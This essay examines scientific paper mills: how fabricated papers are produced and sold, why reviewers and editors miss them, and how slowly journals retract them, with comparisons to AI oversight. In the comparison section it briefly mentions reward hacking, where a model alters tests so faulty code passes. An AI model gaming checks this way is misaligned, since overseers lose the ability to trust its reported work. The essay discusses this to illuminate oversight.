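# When generation outpaces checking: what scientific paper mills teach about overseeing AI

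## What are paper mills, and who was supposed to stop them?

A paper mill is a business that mass-produces low-quality or fabricated research papers and sells authorship on them. Its customers are mostly academics, research students and hospital doctors who need a publication for a degree or a promotion and lack the time, training or equipment to do the research. *Protection of the human gene research literature from contract cheating organizations* (Byrne, Park and colleagues, 2022) recounts that in the 1970s the term meant firms that sold essays and theses to students. The trade in research papers developed later, alongside online journals and career rules that count publications.

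Scientific publishing depends on good faith. *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing* (Richardson, Hong and colleagues, 2025) points out that research is now so specialised that scientists, publishers, universities and funders have to assume the others are making genuine contributions. Several parties still check a paper before it enters the scientific record, and each has some chance of stopping a fabricated one.

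Simpler abuses came before the organised mills. In 2005 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released SCIgen, a program that generates nonsensical computer-science papers, and a conference accepted one of them. Less than a decade later, publishers were withdrawing more than a hundred such papers from conference proceedings. Where journals let authors suggest reviewers, some authors or their agents manipulated the review by supplying false names and contact details. In 2017 the journal *Tumor Biology* retracted 106 articles over manipulated review. (A retraction is a public notice that readers should no longer rely on a paper.) In 2013 the journalist Mara Hvistendahl had already described Chinese firms selling both author places and whole manuscripts.

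### One paper from order to print

In 2019 a correspondent for the Russian news site The Insider documented a test purchase from International Publisher, a registered company with an office in a Moscow skyscraper. The company sold a place in the author list of a paper on project-based learning and students' entrepreneurial skills, which the *Journal of Entrepreneurship Education* published. The paper reported a survey of students in the Siberian city of Omsk. Abalkina (2021) reports in *Publication and collaboration anomalies in academic papers originating from a paper mill* that none of the authors lived or worked in the region or specialised in education. They included journalists and scholars of chemistry, history and engineering, and some of them confirmed that they had bought their places. The company's adverts and contracts allow a fair reconstruction of how such a paper is produced,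 sold and published, although nobody outside the company watched this one being made.

Demand for paper mills begins with employers' rules about publishing. In 2012 the Russian government set a target for the country's share of papers in Web of Science, one of the two databases, along with Scopus, whose listing makes a journal valuable to a career. Universities then wrote publication criteria into contracts, promotions and bonuses. At a forum for journal editors held by the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE, 2020), the microbiologist Elisabeth Bik explained that doctors at Chinese hospitals had to publish to finish medical school or be promoted, but got no time off for research and usually had no research facilities. An employer can easily check whether a listed journal has published a paper under an employee's name, but takes on trust that the employee did the work. The customer also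 has to trust the mill. International Publisher, for example, disclosed the journal's title and the other authors only after payment.

The mill's catalogue let a buyer choose the topic, the position in the author list, the publication date, the database and the journal's quartile (its rank within its field). Abalkina found that the company usually had a manuscript written only after some places had sold. Retraction Watch's *Revealed* (2021) describes an advert on a freelancers' site seeking a writer for one of the company's titles, with the authors' universities already fixed. An article with a near-identical title later appeared in the *International Journal of Emerging Technologies in Learning*, and two of its authors came from those universities. For laboratory papers, mills have probably used the faster method of taking templates of ready-made sentences and changing only the technical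 terms, according to a *BMJ* study of January 2026, *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*. Mills have good reason to check that a manuscript looks publishable, but no reason to check that it is true.

The next step may fall to a broker, who places mill papers in journals, sometimes with the help of editors. International Publisher did its own brokering. In the summer of 2020 it advertised ten papers for a single special issue, and nine of them appeared together in the *International Journal of Emerging Technologies in Learning*. A broker must check whether the journal will accept the paper and whether the databases list it. The company still placed some papers in hijacked journals, which are fraudulent copies of real ones, and apparently had to publish reworked versions elsewhere because it had guaranteed customers a listing.

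Journals ask for each author's name, affiliation and email address at submission, and may ask every author to confirm. Confirmation shows only that someone answers at each address. The investigators writing for Retraction Watch pointed out that a private email address lets the mill impersonate the author and answer any later questions. One participant at the COPE forum described suspect manuscripts whose author lists changed in stages, with enough earlier names kept each time to look legitimate, so that sometimes none of the original names remained at the end.

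The editor reads the manuscript first and can reject it without sending it to reviewers, which is called desk rejection. Ursić, Campbell and Rudan (2026) write in *Journal of Global Health's GUidelines for Authors on Requesting and DIsclosing changes* that most mill papers are rejected at some point, although they give no count. An editor can judge whether the topic fits the journal and whether the work looks competent, but honesty is harder to judge. Ursić and colleagues write that editors should presume authors innocent, and that proving otherwise takes so much time that editors have an incentive to accept requests to add an author. An editor can ask for raw data, but Bik warned that mills often manipulate those too, and that non-specialists can understand little of specialist files.

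The editor also sees very little of the mill's work. Abalkina traced the company's suspected papers to 152 authentic journals, 98 of which had published only one of them. An item check assesses whether one output is acceptable, while a source check assesses whether the producer of many outputs can be trusted. A journal that receives a single tidy manuscript can run an item check but has almost no evidence for a source check.

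If the editor lets the paper through, it goes to peer review, in which other researchers assess it before the journal decides whether to publish. They judge whether the question, methods and conclusions fit together, and generally trust that the survey or experiment happened. When investigators sent the *International Journal of Emerging Technologies in Learning* a list of suspect papers, its editor-in-chief replied that the journal had not known of the fraud, and that every manuscript went through double-blind review and three editorial checks. In double-blind review, reviewers and authors do not learn each other's names. This guards against prejudice, but it also keeps reviewers from noticing when the listed authors have no background in the subject, which was one of the few visible oddities of the Omsk paper.

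The databases Scopus and Web of Science are the last check. They assess journals and leave individual papers to the editors. Their main sanction is deindexing, which means removing a journal from the database. Papers in that journal, including honest ones, then lose much of their career value. After Scopus dropped two of the low-quality journals that International Publisher had relied on early on, the company turned to journals from reputable publishers.

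After publication, readers take over the checking. On PubPeer, a website where readers post criticisms of published papers, volunteers report reused images and other faults that a reviewer who sees only one manuscript could easily miss. Only the journal can retract a paper, and its editors will usually want answers from the authors and their institution first. Publishers have also added integrity staff and shared screening tools. One joint platform, the STM Integrity Hub, includes 49 member organisations, according to the STM Association's 2026 *New report documents publisher investment in research integrity infrastructure*.

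### What a place in the author list costs

People pay for authorship because employers and governments reward it with money and status. Customers are buying an entry in a citation database, and the mills advertise this openly. *BuyTheBy* (Richardson, Hong and Abalkina, 2026) collected 18,710 adverts, dating from 2020 to 2026, from seven mills in seven countries. Of these, 12,012 mention Scopus and 5,136 mention Web of Science. Four of the mills never name an article's target journal, but they often say which databases index it and roughly how it ranks.

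Earlier evidence on prices was patchy. A 2013 investigation had found a Chinese firm asking between $1,600 and $26,300 for a place, and Abalkina recorded prices from €180 to €5,000 at International Publisher. The larger collection gives the first central estimates, in US dollars:

| Place in author list | Median price | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 788 | 57 | 5,631 |
| Second | 676 | 54 | 5,068 |
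| Third | 570 | 48 | 4,505 |
| Fourth | 560 | 42 | 3,379 |
| Fifth | 420 | 36 | 1,800 |

Richardson (2026) therefore calculates in *A scientific paper will cost you around $800* that all five places on one paper would cost about $3,000. Abalkina's older figures are surprisingly close. She valued roughly 2,000 papers that International Publisher offered over nearly three years at $6.5 million, or a little over $3,000 each.

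First authorship is the most expensive position to buy because it often brings the largest reward. About 14 per cent of the suspect papers that Abalkina traced had a first author from China, where, she notes, the first author collects the whole cash reward. *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing*, an editor-in-chief's essay from July 2026, adds that the price rises once a journal has accepted the paper. Local incomes probably affect prices too. The Indian mill in the collection priced every author slot on an article below $150, according to Retraction Watch's *Buying a first author slot can cost you*. Richardson told the site that "anything that could be counted toward a reputation is for sale", and the mill also sold textbook authorship, patents and national awards.

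These are asking prices from a handful of mills that advertise in public, which the researchers chose partly for convenience. Nobody knows what share of the places sold. After one Russian mill discovered that researchers were monitoring its site, it added 17,763 fake contracts. The researchers could remove them because the price was always zero and the purchase button did not work.

### Fabricated, worthless and mistaken papers

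Counts of "paper mill papers" tend to combine different problems. A fabricated paper reports data or experiments that never existed. A worthless paper may use real data and correct arithmetic to answer a question nobody had reason to ask. Mills can produce such papers quickly by reanalysing large public datasets. *Journal of Global Health’s Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories*, a July 2025 editorial in that journal, set out to curb this practice. Other papers contain honest errors, where a real laboratory did real work and got something wrong. Authorship can be sold on any of these papers. International Publisher said that it also sold places on good manuscripts by established scientists, so the research in a paper with sold authorship may be sound and only the author list false.

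When a paper contains a wrong gene sequence, it can be hard to tell fraud from an honest mistake. Researchers checked more than 11,700 papers for errors in the short genetic sequences that laboratories use as reagents, and found 712 with at least one sequence that did not match its description. Part of the sample was targeted, so this is not an estimate for the whole literature. Bishop (2026), in *Paper Mills*, takes such errors as a sign that somebody filled in a template. Byrne and colleagues accept that a wrong sequence can be an honest mistake, and put more weight on implausible errors, such as a reagent supposedly aimed at a human gene that matches no human gene. Their reading seems better, though it still leaves many papers that nobody can classify from the text alone.

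Signs of fraud can also appear in honest papers. Bik listed private email addresses as a warning sign of a mill paper, but Abalkina points out that many legitimate Russian scholars use them. A sound item that a test flags as bad is called a false positive. The proportion of flags that are false positives depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all items that are bad. When bad papers are rare, even a fairly accurate test can flag more honest papers than fraudulent ones.

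### The comparison with AI oversight

In AI oversight, people or automated checkers judge and correct what AI systems produce and do. The outputs include essays, computer programs, scientific analyses and actions taken on a user's behalf. Scalable oversight means methods intended to keep that work reliable when the outputs are too many, or too hard, for unaided people to judge. Many of these methods use an AI judge, a language model that scores, reviews or criticises the output of a person or another model. Overseers look for failures such as reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by satisfying the test instead of doing the intended task. For example, a model told to repair a faulty program might alter the tests so that the faulty version passes.

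Both settings depend on checking capacity, the total skilled time and computing available for judging outputs in a given period. For mills, the imbalance between generating and checking papers predates language models. Genuine research on a human gene can take years, whereas Byrne and colleagues judged in 2022 that the slowest step for a mill was probably peer review. Writing still took effort, and Ursić and colleagues think the difficulty of producing papers limited the mills' growth until AI tools helped to remove it.

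To see why that cost matters, suppose a mill collects $3,000 for a published paper and nothing for a rejected one. If each attempt costs $600, the mill breaks even when one in five succeeds. At $60 an attempt, it breaks even at one in fifty. At that rate, journals must handle ten times as many submissions for every paper the mill publishes, and each submission still takes an editor or reviewer as long to check as before.

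The claim to test is that, for both research papers and AI outputs, the effort needed to make a plausible item falls faster than the effort needed to judge it. The claim would fail for AI wherever checking gets easier at the same pace, as it might for a proof that a computer can verify line by line. It would fail for publishing if journals could judge a manuscript, or the business that sent it, with about as little effort as a mill needs to produce another.

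## How far did fabrication outrun correction?

Journals retract far more papers than they did twenty years ago, and readers publicly criticise far more of them. Whether this is progress depends on how fast paper mills grew over the same period. In August 2025, Richardson and colleagues compared the two trends, starting from lists of suspect papers that expert investigators had compiled. Investigators build such lists by searching, by eye or with software, for unexpected similarities between supposedly unrelated papers. Together, the lists contained 32,786 different papers.

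For comparison, the researchers took 47,387 retraction records from Retraction Watch's database and 105,325 papers with comments on PubPeer, both as they stood in early 2024. They counted the papers in each group by year of publication and estimated how long each yearly count took to double. The last column below extends those rates over six years.

| Papers, by year of publication | Doubling time | Growth over six years |
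|---|---|---|
| Suspected mill papers | 1.5 years | 16-fold |
| Papers later retracted | 3.3 years | 3.5-fold |
| Papers criticised on PubPeer | 3.6 years | 3.2-fold |
| All papers | 15 years | 1.3-fold |

At these rates, the number of suspected mill papers doubles four times in six years, growing 16-fold, while the number of retracted papers doubles only 1.8 times, growing about 3.5-fold. The number of retracted papers for each suspected mill paper therefore falls to about 22 per cent of its starting level, halving roughly every two years and nine months.

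That ratio counts every retraction, including those for honest mistakes and for frauds by lone scientists, so it isn't the share of mill papers that journals retract. Journals could keep up with the mills for a while by making mill papers a larger share of their retractions. Their room to do this is limited, because suspected mill papers already outnumber the papers retracted each year.

These growth rates also cannot last. If mill papers made up 1 per cent of the literature today, at these rates they would make up all of it in about eleven years. The doubling times describe a specific and fairly old period. Richardson and colleagues projected their trends forward from 2020, two years before ChatGPT's release, so the later part of the mills' curve is an extrapolation.

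A harder objection is that if more people hunt for mill papers each year, they will find more even when the number of mill papers stays the same. Richardson and colleagues concede that large-scale fraud may always have existed and only recently come to light. Sorting papers by publication year partly addresses this, since a search of the archive for a telltale phrase can find a paper from 2008 as easily as one from 2018. But it doesn't help find early mills whose templates nobody has recognised. The earliest suspected mill paper that a journal has retracted dates from 2004, according to Live Science's *Fake studies are slowing lifesaving medical research*, and it is unclear when mills began to operate at scale.

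Some evidence against a pure detection effect comes from six neighbouring subfields of RNA biology. The researchers compared how often journals in each subfield published errata, which correct ordinary mistakes, with how often they retracted papers. Errata ran at between 1.5 and 2.5 per cent in all six, so readers seem to have rechecked the six literatures about equally. Retractions, however, stood at about 0.1 per cent for papers on the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 but peaked at around 4 per cent for papers on long non-coding RNAs and on microRNAs in cancer, two topics that investigators already suspected of attracting mills. If extra scrutiny alone explained the difference, those two topics should have had more errata as well. But investigators hunting for fraud may report only fraud, so the comparison is only suggestive, and it cannot confirm that mill output doubled every 1.5 years.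 Mill output would still have outgrown retractions if it had doubled only every three years, because it would then have grown fourfold in six years, against 3.5-fold for retracted papers.

### From a complaint to a retraction notice

A reader who recognises a reused image can post it on PubPeer in a few minutes, but the journal's inquiries to the authors and their university take much longer. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026) describes the editor's possible responses. A correction repairs a minor flaw and leaves the findings in place. An expression of concern warns readers while an investigation continues. A retraction usually leaves the paper online with a watermark, an altered title and a notice giving the reason. In the most serious cases, the publisher may remove the paper.

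Correction can be delayed at every stage. *Retractions of publications on central nervous system tumors*, a survey of retracted brain-tumour research, lists likely causes of delay that include unstandardised procedures, complicated investigations and disagreement among authors or institutions. Richardson and colleagues write that universities have a conflict of interest when they investigate their own scientists, and that some of the volunteers who expose fraud have faced legal threats.

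Most suspect papers are never retracted. The researchers could match 29,956 papers in their corpus to OpenAlex, an open index of research, and journals had retracted 8,589 of them, or 28.7 per cent. Extrapolating from the trends, they estimated that only about 25 per cent of suspected mill papers will ever be retracted. The forecast assumes that publishers will keep behaving much as they have, so it could be wrong if even a few of them start retracting many more papers.

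Some of the 21,367 unretracted suspect papers must be honest work that happens to resemble a mill's. But nearly 12,800 of them, or six in ten, would have to be honest for journals to have retracted half of the genuine mill papers. That would be a very poor record for lists compiled by specialists, though nobody has checked all the papers.

The evidence is stronger for a smaller group of papers. Richardson and colleagues collected PubPeer reports of the same image appearing in different papers, and built a network by linking the papers that shared an image. They discarded any connected group of fewer than 30 papers. They also discarded any group in which a spot check of five links found one that did not concern an image shared between papers. That left 2,213 papers joined by 4,188 links, with 622 papers in the largest group. Papers that shared images also tended to appear at about the same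 time and with the same publishers, as one would expect if a mill reused a stock of images and placed its papers in batches.

Two unrelated experiments do not yield the same photograph. A few of the 2,213 papers may be honest originals from which a mill copied, but the rest cannot describe real work accurately. Journals had retracted 34.1 per cent of the 2,213, only a slightly higher share than in the full corpus, so doubtful accusations are unlikely to be the main reason so many suspect papers have not been retracted.

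The papers' age does not explain the low retraction rate either, although recent papers have had less time to be retracted. Half of the papers in the image network came out in 2018 or earlier, so they had been in print for more than five years when the researchers downloaded their retraction data in March 2024. Even if every retraction had been in that older half, almost a third of those papers would have remained unretracted. Retraction Watch's *Fighting coordinated publication fraud is like ‘emptying an overflowing bathtub’* (2025) reports that the 28.7 per cent figure comes from data through 2020, so even the newest of those papers would have had about three years to be retracted.

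### How long a retraction takes

Candal-Pedreira, Guerra-Tort and colleagues (2024), in *Retracted papers originating from paper mills*, examined 416 papers that journals had retracted in 2022 and that Retraction Watch had classed as mill products. The median delay between publication and retraction was 1,247 days, or about three years and five months. The middle half of the papers took between two and a half and just over four and a half years. The researchers excluded papers retracted within a year of publication to allow time for citations to build up, which will have raised the median somewhat.

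Studies of single fields, which include retractions of every kind, found shorter times. The median in the brain-tumour survey was 805.5 days overall and 849 days for misconduct. In *Retractions in Rheumatology* the median was 18 months, but nearly a third of the papers took more than three years. Rheumatology journals did not get significantly faster over time. Their median was 21 months in the 2000s, 16 in the 2010s and 17 from 2020 to 2023, when the number of retractions rose steeply.

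All these figures make correction look faster than it is, because they include only papers that were eventually retracted. A fabricated paper still unretracted after twenty years doesn't affect the median time to retraction. By Richardson and colleagues' figures, most suspected mill papers have not been retracted.

Growth in mill output also makes the delay more damaging. If output doubles every year and a half, it grows nearly fivefold in the three years and five months that a retraction typically takes. A journal working at that pace is therefore retracting papers from a time when mills produced about a fifth as much as they do now. Even if publishers hired enough staff to handle every current complaint, they could still fall behind.

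Publishers can avoid such delays. Among the ten publishers that Oppenlaender compared, the median delay ranged from 41 days at IEEE, the engineering society, to 1,568 days at PLOS, with Elsevier at 558 and Springer Nature at 643. However, the database marks 9,526 of IEEE's 10,094 retractions as carrying limited or no information, so readers often cannot learn what was wrong or which related papers to recheck. A long median can also reflect well on a publisher, because reopening old cases lengthens it. In 2026, a BMJ Group journal raised its average delay when it retracted a paper on stents nine years after a journalist had questioned it, as Retraction Watch reported.

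### Hindawi and the batches of 2026

The largest clean-up so far took place at Hindawi, an open-access publisher that the American company Wiley bought in 2021 for $298 million. Mills had placed large numbers of papers in its journals, many through special issues, which are themed collections that guest editors assemble. Wiley stopped publishing Hindawi's special issues in October 2022 and resumed in January 2023. It said the pause had cost about $9 million in revenue. Hindawi's retractions surged over 2022 and 2023. In December 2023 Wiley reported that the disruption at Hindawi had reduced its revenue by $18 million in one quarter, and announced that it would stop using the Hindawi name.

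By February 2026 the database held 11,486 Hindawi retractions, a quarter of the total for all ten publishers in Oppenlaender's comparison. Hindawi had retracted 320 of every 10,000 research articles it published, compared with about four at Elsevier. Journals worldwide retracted more than 10,000 papers in 2023, a record, and almost 8,000 of them were in the health and basic life sciences, according to The Scientist's *Rising retraction rates*. In rheumatology, Hindawi alone accounted for 74 of that year's 105 retractions.

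Hindawi's median delay was 480 days, well under half the delay for the mill papers retracted in 2022. Its grounds for retraction may explain the difference. About 77 per cent of its notices cite concerns about peer review, and 90 per cent cite the involvement of a third party. Evidence that somebody has corrupted the review of a whole collection bears on every paper in it, so the publisher can probably act without first proving each dataset false. This amounts to checking the source after publication, but it puts honest authors at risk if their papers sit in a corrupted collection.

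Other publishers have also moved towards retracting papers in batches. Richardson and colleagues found that most retractions in 2023 came in groups of more than ten, for the first time since IEEE withdrew a mass of conference papers around 2010. *Biomedicine & Pharmacotherapy*, an Elsevier journal, had retracted 35 of the 416 mill papers in the 2022 sample, more than any other journal. In 2026 it retracted 136 more papers, so the earlier retractions had evidently left many suspect papers in place. Retraction Watch's *Elsevier journal previously targeted by paper mills has retracted 136 papers* (2026) quotes the publisher as saying that a comprehensive review had raised concerns about images, citations and changes in authorship.

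Changes in authorship came up again at *Ceramics International*, which began a series of 56 retractions in July. An independent expert requested more than 50 of them, according to Retraction Watch's *Ceramics journal pulls dozens of papers flagged for integrity concerns* (2026). The physics publisher IOP Publishing retracted nearly 100 papers from three sets of conference proceedings because of "tortured phrases", the odd synonyms that appear when somebody rewords a text to get it past a plagiarism detector. An attentive reader would almost certainly have noticed phrases such as "savvy lattices" and "shrewd homes" (presumably once "smart grids" and "smart homes"), which Retraction Watch's *‘Cerebral torment’* (2026) gives as examples.

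The database has kept growing as a result. Richardson and colleagues downloaded 47,387 records in March 2024. The database had passed 64,000 retractions by about May 2026, and the most recent total, in Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads*, is over 68,000. Mills account for an unknown part of the increase, because many notices give no clear cause and others concern plagiarism, error or editors' conflicts of interest.

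These totals are a poor guide to where the fraud is. Elsevier's low rate could mean that its journals published less bad work or that they retracted less of it. *Retraction data are still useless* (2026), a blog post from the University of Regensburg, puts retractions at between 0.02 and 0.04 per cent of all articles, and at about 0.2 per cent in recent years, but estimates that 40 to over 80 per cent of the unretracted literature is unreliable. That estimate covers much more than fabrication. Retracted papers are still a selective sample, because they include only those that somebody examined and somebody else agreed to withdraw. A rising total is good evidence that publishers are doing more, but it doesn't reliably show how much fraud remains.

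### Removing a whole journal

Richardson and colleagues estimated that only about 10 per cent of suspected mill papers will ever be in a deindexed journal. Deindexing ought to be quicker, because one database decision affects every paper in a journal, but Scopus and Web of Science each drop around a hundred journals a year, and the researchers found suspected mill papers in about ten times as many. Some databases also keep a journal's old papers after dropping it.

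The researchers also tracked how a broker responded. The Academic Research and Development Association, or ARDA, sells conference places, thesis writing and publication in journals, and its website lists the journals in which it guarantees acceptance. The researchers used copies of the site saved by the Internet Archive to reconstruct the list for the period from January 2018 to March 2024. It grew from 14 journals to 86, and 188 different journals appeared on it over that period. Some of them published papers unrelated to their subject, such as an article on roasting hazelnuts in a journal of HIV/AIDS care. In five journals that the researchers checked in full, between 34 and 98.7 per cent of the articles fell outside the stated subject.

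Scopus was good at spotting ARDA's journals. It later dropped 13 of the 39 Scopus-listed titles that ARDA offered in 2020, or a third, compared with 147 of all 27,197 journals in Scopus that year, or about half of one per cent. A journal on ARDA's list was therefore about 60 times as likely to be dropped as the average journal. But ARDA could replace dropped titles just by editing a web page. In May 2021 it deleted a group of titles that Scopus had dropped in 2020 or 2021 and then added new ones, a practice that Richardson and colleagues call journal hopping.

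ARDA is one broker, and it may not have controlled every journal it advertised. Still, the episode shows that deindexing can penalize journals without stopping the seller, which carried on with other journals. To hurt ARDA, Scopus would have had to remove journals faster than the company could recruit replacements, but ARDA's list grew sixfold over those six years.

Delisting may work better on publishers with a reputation to protect. *Science of the Total Environment*, a very large Elsevier journal, lost its place in Web of Science in November 2025 after a period on hold over the quality of its articles. In 2026 it retracted 165 papers, most of them for suspicious changes in authorship or editors' conflicts of interest, according to Retraction Watch's *Elsevier journal retracts 100+ papers for authorship issues, editor conflicts of interest* (2026). The sequence was similar but slower at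 *Bioengineered*, a Taylor & Francis journal. Web of Science put it on hold in 2024 and delisted it in May 2025, and the publisher stopped taking new submissions two months later. Retraction Watch's *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues* (2026) describes a batch of retractions from October 2026, more than two years after the hold began, in a continuing investigation of suspected mill activity. Both batches came after the delistings, as one would expect if delisting pushed the publishers to act, though they may already have been investigating.

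### Citations that outlast exposure

A retraction notice appears on the retracted paper but doesn't change the documents that have already cited it. The 416 mill papers in the Candal-Pedreira sample had collected 8,689 citations, with a median of 16 each. Some of those citations came from other retracted papers, mostly from mills as well, which had cited 178 of the 416. Mills also sell citations, so a high count doesn't show that real scientists found a paper useful.

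Citations in patents and medical guidelines are more worrying, because the people who write those documents have no obvious reason to help a paper mill. McIntosh (2026), in *Tracing high-profile attention to questionable research*, followed nearly 2,000 publications connected with the Pharmakon Neuroscience Network, a name that began to appear in 2019 as an affiliation on papers with co-authors from several countries. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) explains that no such network of scientists existed and that the affiliation was part of a scheme to sell authorship. The papers also acknowledged a funder that did not exist, according to *Beyond Retractions* (2026), a case study of the same network.

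Patents had cited 480 of these publications, roughly one in four. Policy documents had cited 57 and clinical guidelines 12. These counts set an upper limit on the harm, because a patent may mention a paper only as background and a guideline may cite a study to dismiss it. Some of the research may also be sound despite the sold authorship. Twelve papers in clinical guidelines is still an uncomfortable number for a single network, because such references can spread. AusDoc's *Retracted studies ‘contaminate’ 157 clinical practice guidelines, BMJ study finds* reports a warning that one retracted study may influence three systematic reviews, each of which may then feed into three guidelines. The BMJ study covered retractions for any reason.

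Checking references against a list of retractions would catch only part of this. Journals have retracted some of the Pharmakon papers, but *Beyond Retractions* describes the wider contamination as persisting. A patent examiner or guideline panel that looks up an unretracted paper will see no sign of a problem.

Investigators exposed the network in August 2022. McIntosh traced 278 of its authors beyond that date and found that more than 90 per cent continued to publish and 23 per cent had links to a research grant. Some may have joined a paper without knowing what the network was. McIntosh wants funders to examine an applicant's co-authors and the structure of their collaborations as well as citation counts. A mill's customers may have bought citations along with the paper.

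## Why did reviewers and editors let fabricated papers through?

An editor accepted every one of these suspect papers, usually at a journal that promises peer review. Some editors and reviewers were honest and saw nothing wrong. Others were working with the mill, and some reviewers did not exist. More time or data could help an honest reviewer detect fabrication, but neither would stop an editor who takes money to accept a paper.

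### How many errors do honest reviewers find?

Much of the evidence on honest reviewers comes from the *BMJ*, a British medical journal that tested its own reviewers by planting errors in manuscripts. *Effect on the Quality of Peer-Review of Blinding Reviewers* (Godlee et al., 1998) describes the first of these experiments. The researchers added eight weaknesses to a paper that the journal was about to publish and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses. Hiding the authors' names from some reviewers and requiring some to sign their reports made no significant difference. *Peer review* (Smith, 1997), an editorial by the journal's editor at the time, adds that nobody found more than five of the errors and 16 per cent found none.

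*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a larger trial that tested whether training would help. Over several months, 607 *BMJ* reviewers each received the same three papers, and every paper contained nine major and five minor errors of method. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Between the first two papers, one group attended a workshop, another received a self-teaching package and a control group received neither. The trained reviewers then found about three major errors, against 2.13 in the control group, but six months later there was no longer any evidence of a benefit.

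Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a later review of ten trials, concludes that training may have little or no effect on the quality of reviews. Only one of the trials, with 418 reviewers, measured how many errors reviewers found. Trained reviewers found an average of 3.25 of the nine errors, compared with 2.7 for untrained reviewers.

Counting missed errors probably makes reviewers look worse than they are, because an editor who only needs to know whether to publish can get a useful answer from an incomplete list. One reviewer in the *BMJ*'s eight-error experiment later wrote to *Times Higher Education* that the paper had seemed beyond repair. The reviewer had listed three fatal flaws and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted more. In the training trial, 76 per cent of the untrained reviewers recommended rejecting the second paper, even though they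 found fewer than a quarter of its major errors.

But this helps only if the paper has visible flaws. The planted errors were mistakes of method that a careful reader could find in the text. One was biased randomisation, an unfair way of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60 per cent of the reviewers who rejected the papers noticed it, compared with fewer than 40 per cent of those who did not reject them. Somebody inventing a trial can describe fair randomisation just as easily as unfair randomisation, so reviewers are probably less likely to catch a competent fabrication than they were to catch the planted errors.

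Adding reviewers would still leave many major errors undetected. If each reviewer independently had a 29 per cent chance of finding each major error, two would together find about 50 per cent and three about 64 per cent. The real gain would be smaller, because reviewers tend to notice the same obvious errors and miss the same obscure ones.

### What a reviewer can see

A reviewer normally receives a description of the methods, tables and graphs summarising the results, and perhaps a few images. The authors keep the raw measurements, laboratory notebooks and patient records. Suppose a table reports that a drug shrank tumours in twenty mice by an average of 40 per cent. The reviewer can check whether the statistical test suits the experiment and whether the conclusion follows from the table, but neither check can establish that the experiment took place.

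Smith (2006), writing in *Peer review* after he had left the *BMJ*, calls a reviewer who asks for raw data, repeats the analyses and checks all the references "vanishingly rare". The *BMJ* could demand authors' data but did so only once or twice, because examining it proved difficult, slow and expensive. Smith put the average cost of peer review at about £100 per submission, and nearer £1,000 for a paper that went through the whole process. Both figures would have been higher if reviewers had not often worked for nothing.

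Trusting authors makes sense when fraud is rare. Richardson and colleagues cite a 2002 survey of American scientists with federal health funding, in which 0.2 per cent of mid-career researchers and 0.5 per cent of younger ones admitted falsifying data in the previous three years. People under-report their own misconduct, but suppose that one submission in 200 is fabricated. A journal that audited every submission would examine 199 honest papers for each fabricated one. If one in ten were fabricated, it would examine only nine. Trusting authors therefore makes less sense as mills submit more papers, but editors who still think fraud is rare have no reason to change their procedures.

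But missing data cannot explain every failure. Richardson and colleagues also cite a check of more than 20,000 published articles that found inappropriately duplicated images in 3.8 per cent of them. At least half of those cases suggested deliberate manipulation. The duplication was visible in the articles, but a reviewer would have had to compare the images closely to notice it.

Journals can fail to recognise their own papers. Smith recounts an experiment in which the psychologists Peters and Ceci took 12 published articles, slightly changed the titles and openings, replaced the authors and institutions with invented ones, and sent each article back to the journal that had published it. Only three journals noticed. Eight of the other nine rejected the paper for poor quality, so the reviewers may have been judging the authors' apparent standing as well as the work.

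Other papers should have been easy to stop. In 2021 a special issue of the *Arabian Journal of Geosciences* included articles that linked geoscience with aerobics and dance training. The journal later retracted 44 articles. Reviewers wouldn't have needed raw data to reject papers like these, so it seems more likely that nobody independent had read them.

### The editors who accepted too many bad papers

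*PLOS ONE*, a very large open-access journal, publishes the name of the editor who handled each paper. Richardson and colleagues used these names to test whether bad papers were spread evenly among editors. They had records of 276,956 articles and 18,329 editors. The journal had retracted 702 of these articles, and readers had commented on PubPeer about 2,241.

The researchers counted how many papers each editor had accepted each year and how many of those the journal later retracted. They then calculated the probability that an editor would have at least that many retractions by chance, given the journal's retraction rate for papers from each year. They used the Poisson binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible total when separate events have different chances of happening. Using a separate rate for each year kept them from blaming editors merely for working in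 years with high retraction rates.

A simplified version of the test assumes that every article has the same chance of being retracted. About one in 400 of the journal's articles was retracted, so an editor who accepted 100 articles would have 0.25 retractions on average. Such an editor would have five or more by chance only about once in 150,000 cases.

Testing 18,329 editors at the ordinary 5 per cent threshold could flag as many as 900 by chance, so the researchers applied a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged editors to 5 per cent. This left 22 editors with too many retractions and 33 with too many papers criticised on PubPeer, and some were in both groups. They also included editors whose own submissions had gone to flagged colleagues unusually often, which brought the total to 45.

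Those 45 people made up 0.25 per cent of the journal's editors. They handled 1.3 per cent of its articles but 30.2 per cent of its retracted ones. By these figures, the journal retracted about 59 of every 1,000 papers they accepted, compared with fewer than two of every 1,000 accepted by other editors. Twenty-five of the 45 had also written papers that *PLOS ONE* retracted.

The researchers next mapped who had edited whose work. One tightly connected group of editors, at institutions in four countries, served between 2020 and 2023 and sent most of their own submissions to one another. *PLOS ONE* has retracted more than half of the articles this group accepted, with almost identical notices citing concerns about authorship, competing interests and peer review. Authors could recommend an editor, and the journal often struggled to find one, so they could get a manuscript to a friend without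 much difficulty.

*PLOS ONE* had found much of this itself. In March 2022, one of its editors noticed something odd in a batch of agriculture manuscripts, according to Retraction Watch. The Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP reports that 41 authors and editors were each responsible for ten or more of the submissions under investigation. Authors had requested the same editor for a quarter of the submissions, and that editor oversaw more than 30. Retraction Watch's *PLOS ONE to retract more than 100 papers for manipulated peer review* (2022) quotes the journal as saying a tiny fraction of its editorial board seemed to be involved. Some authors protested, and the journal had not identified faults in the papers' content.

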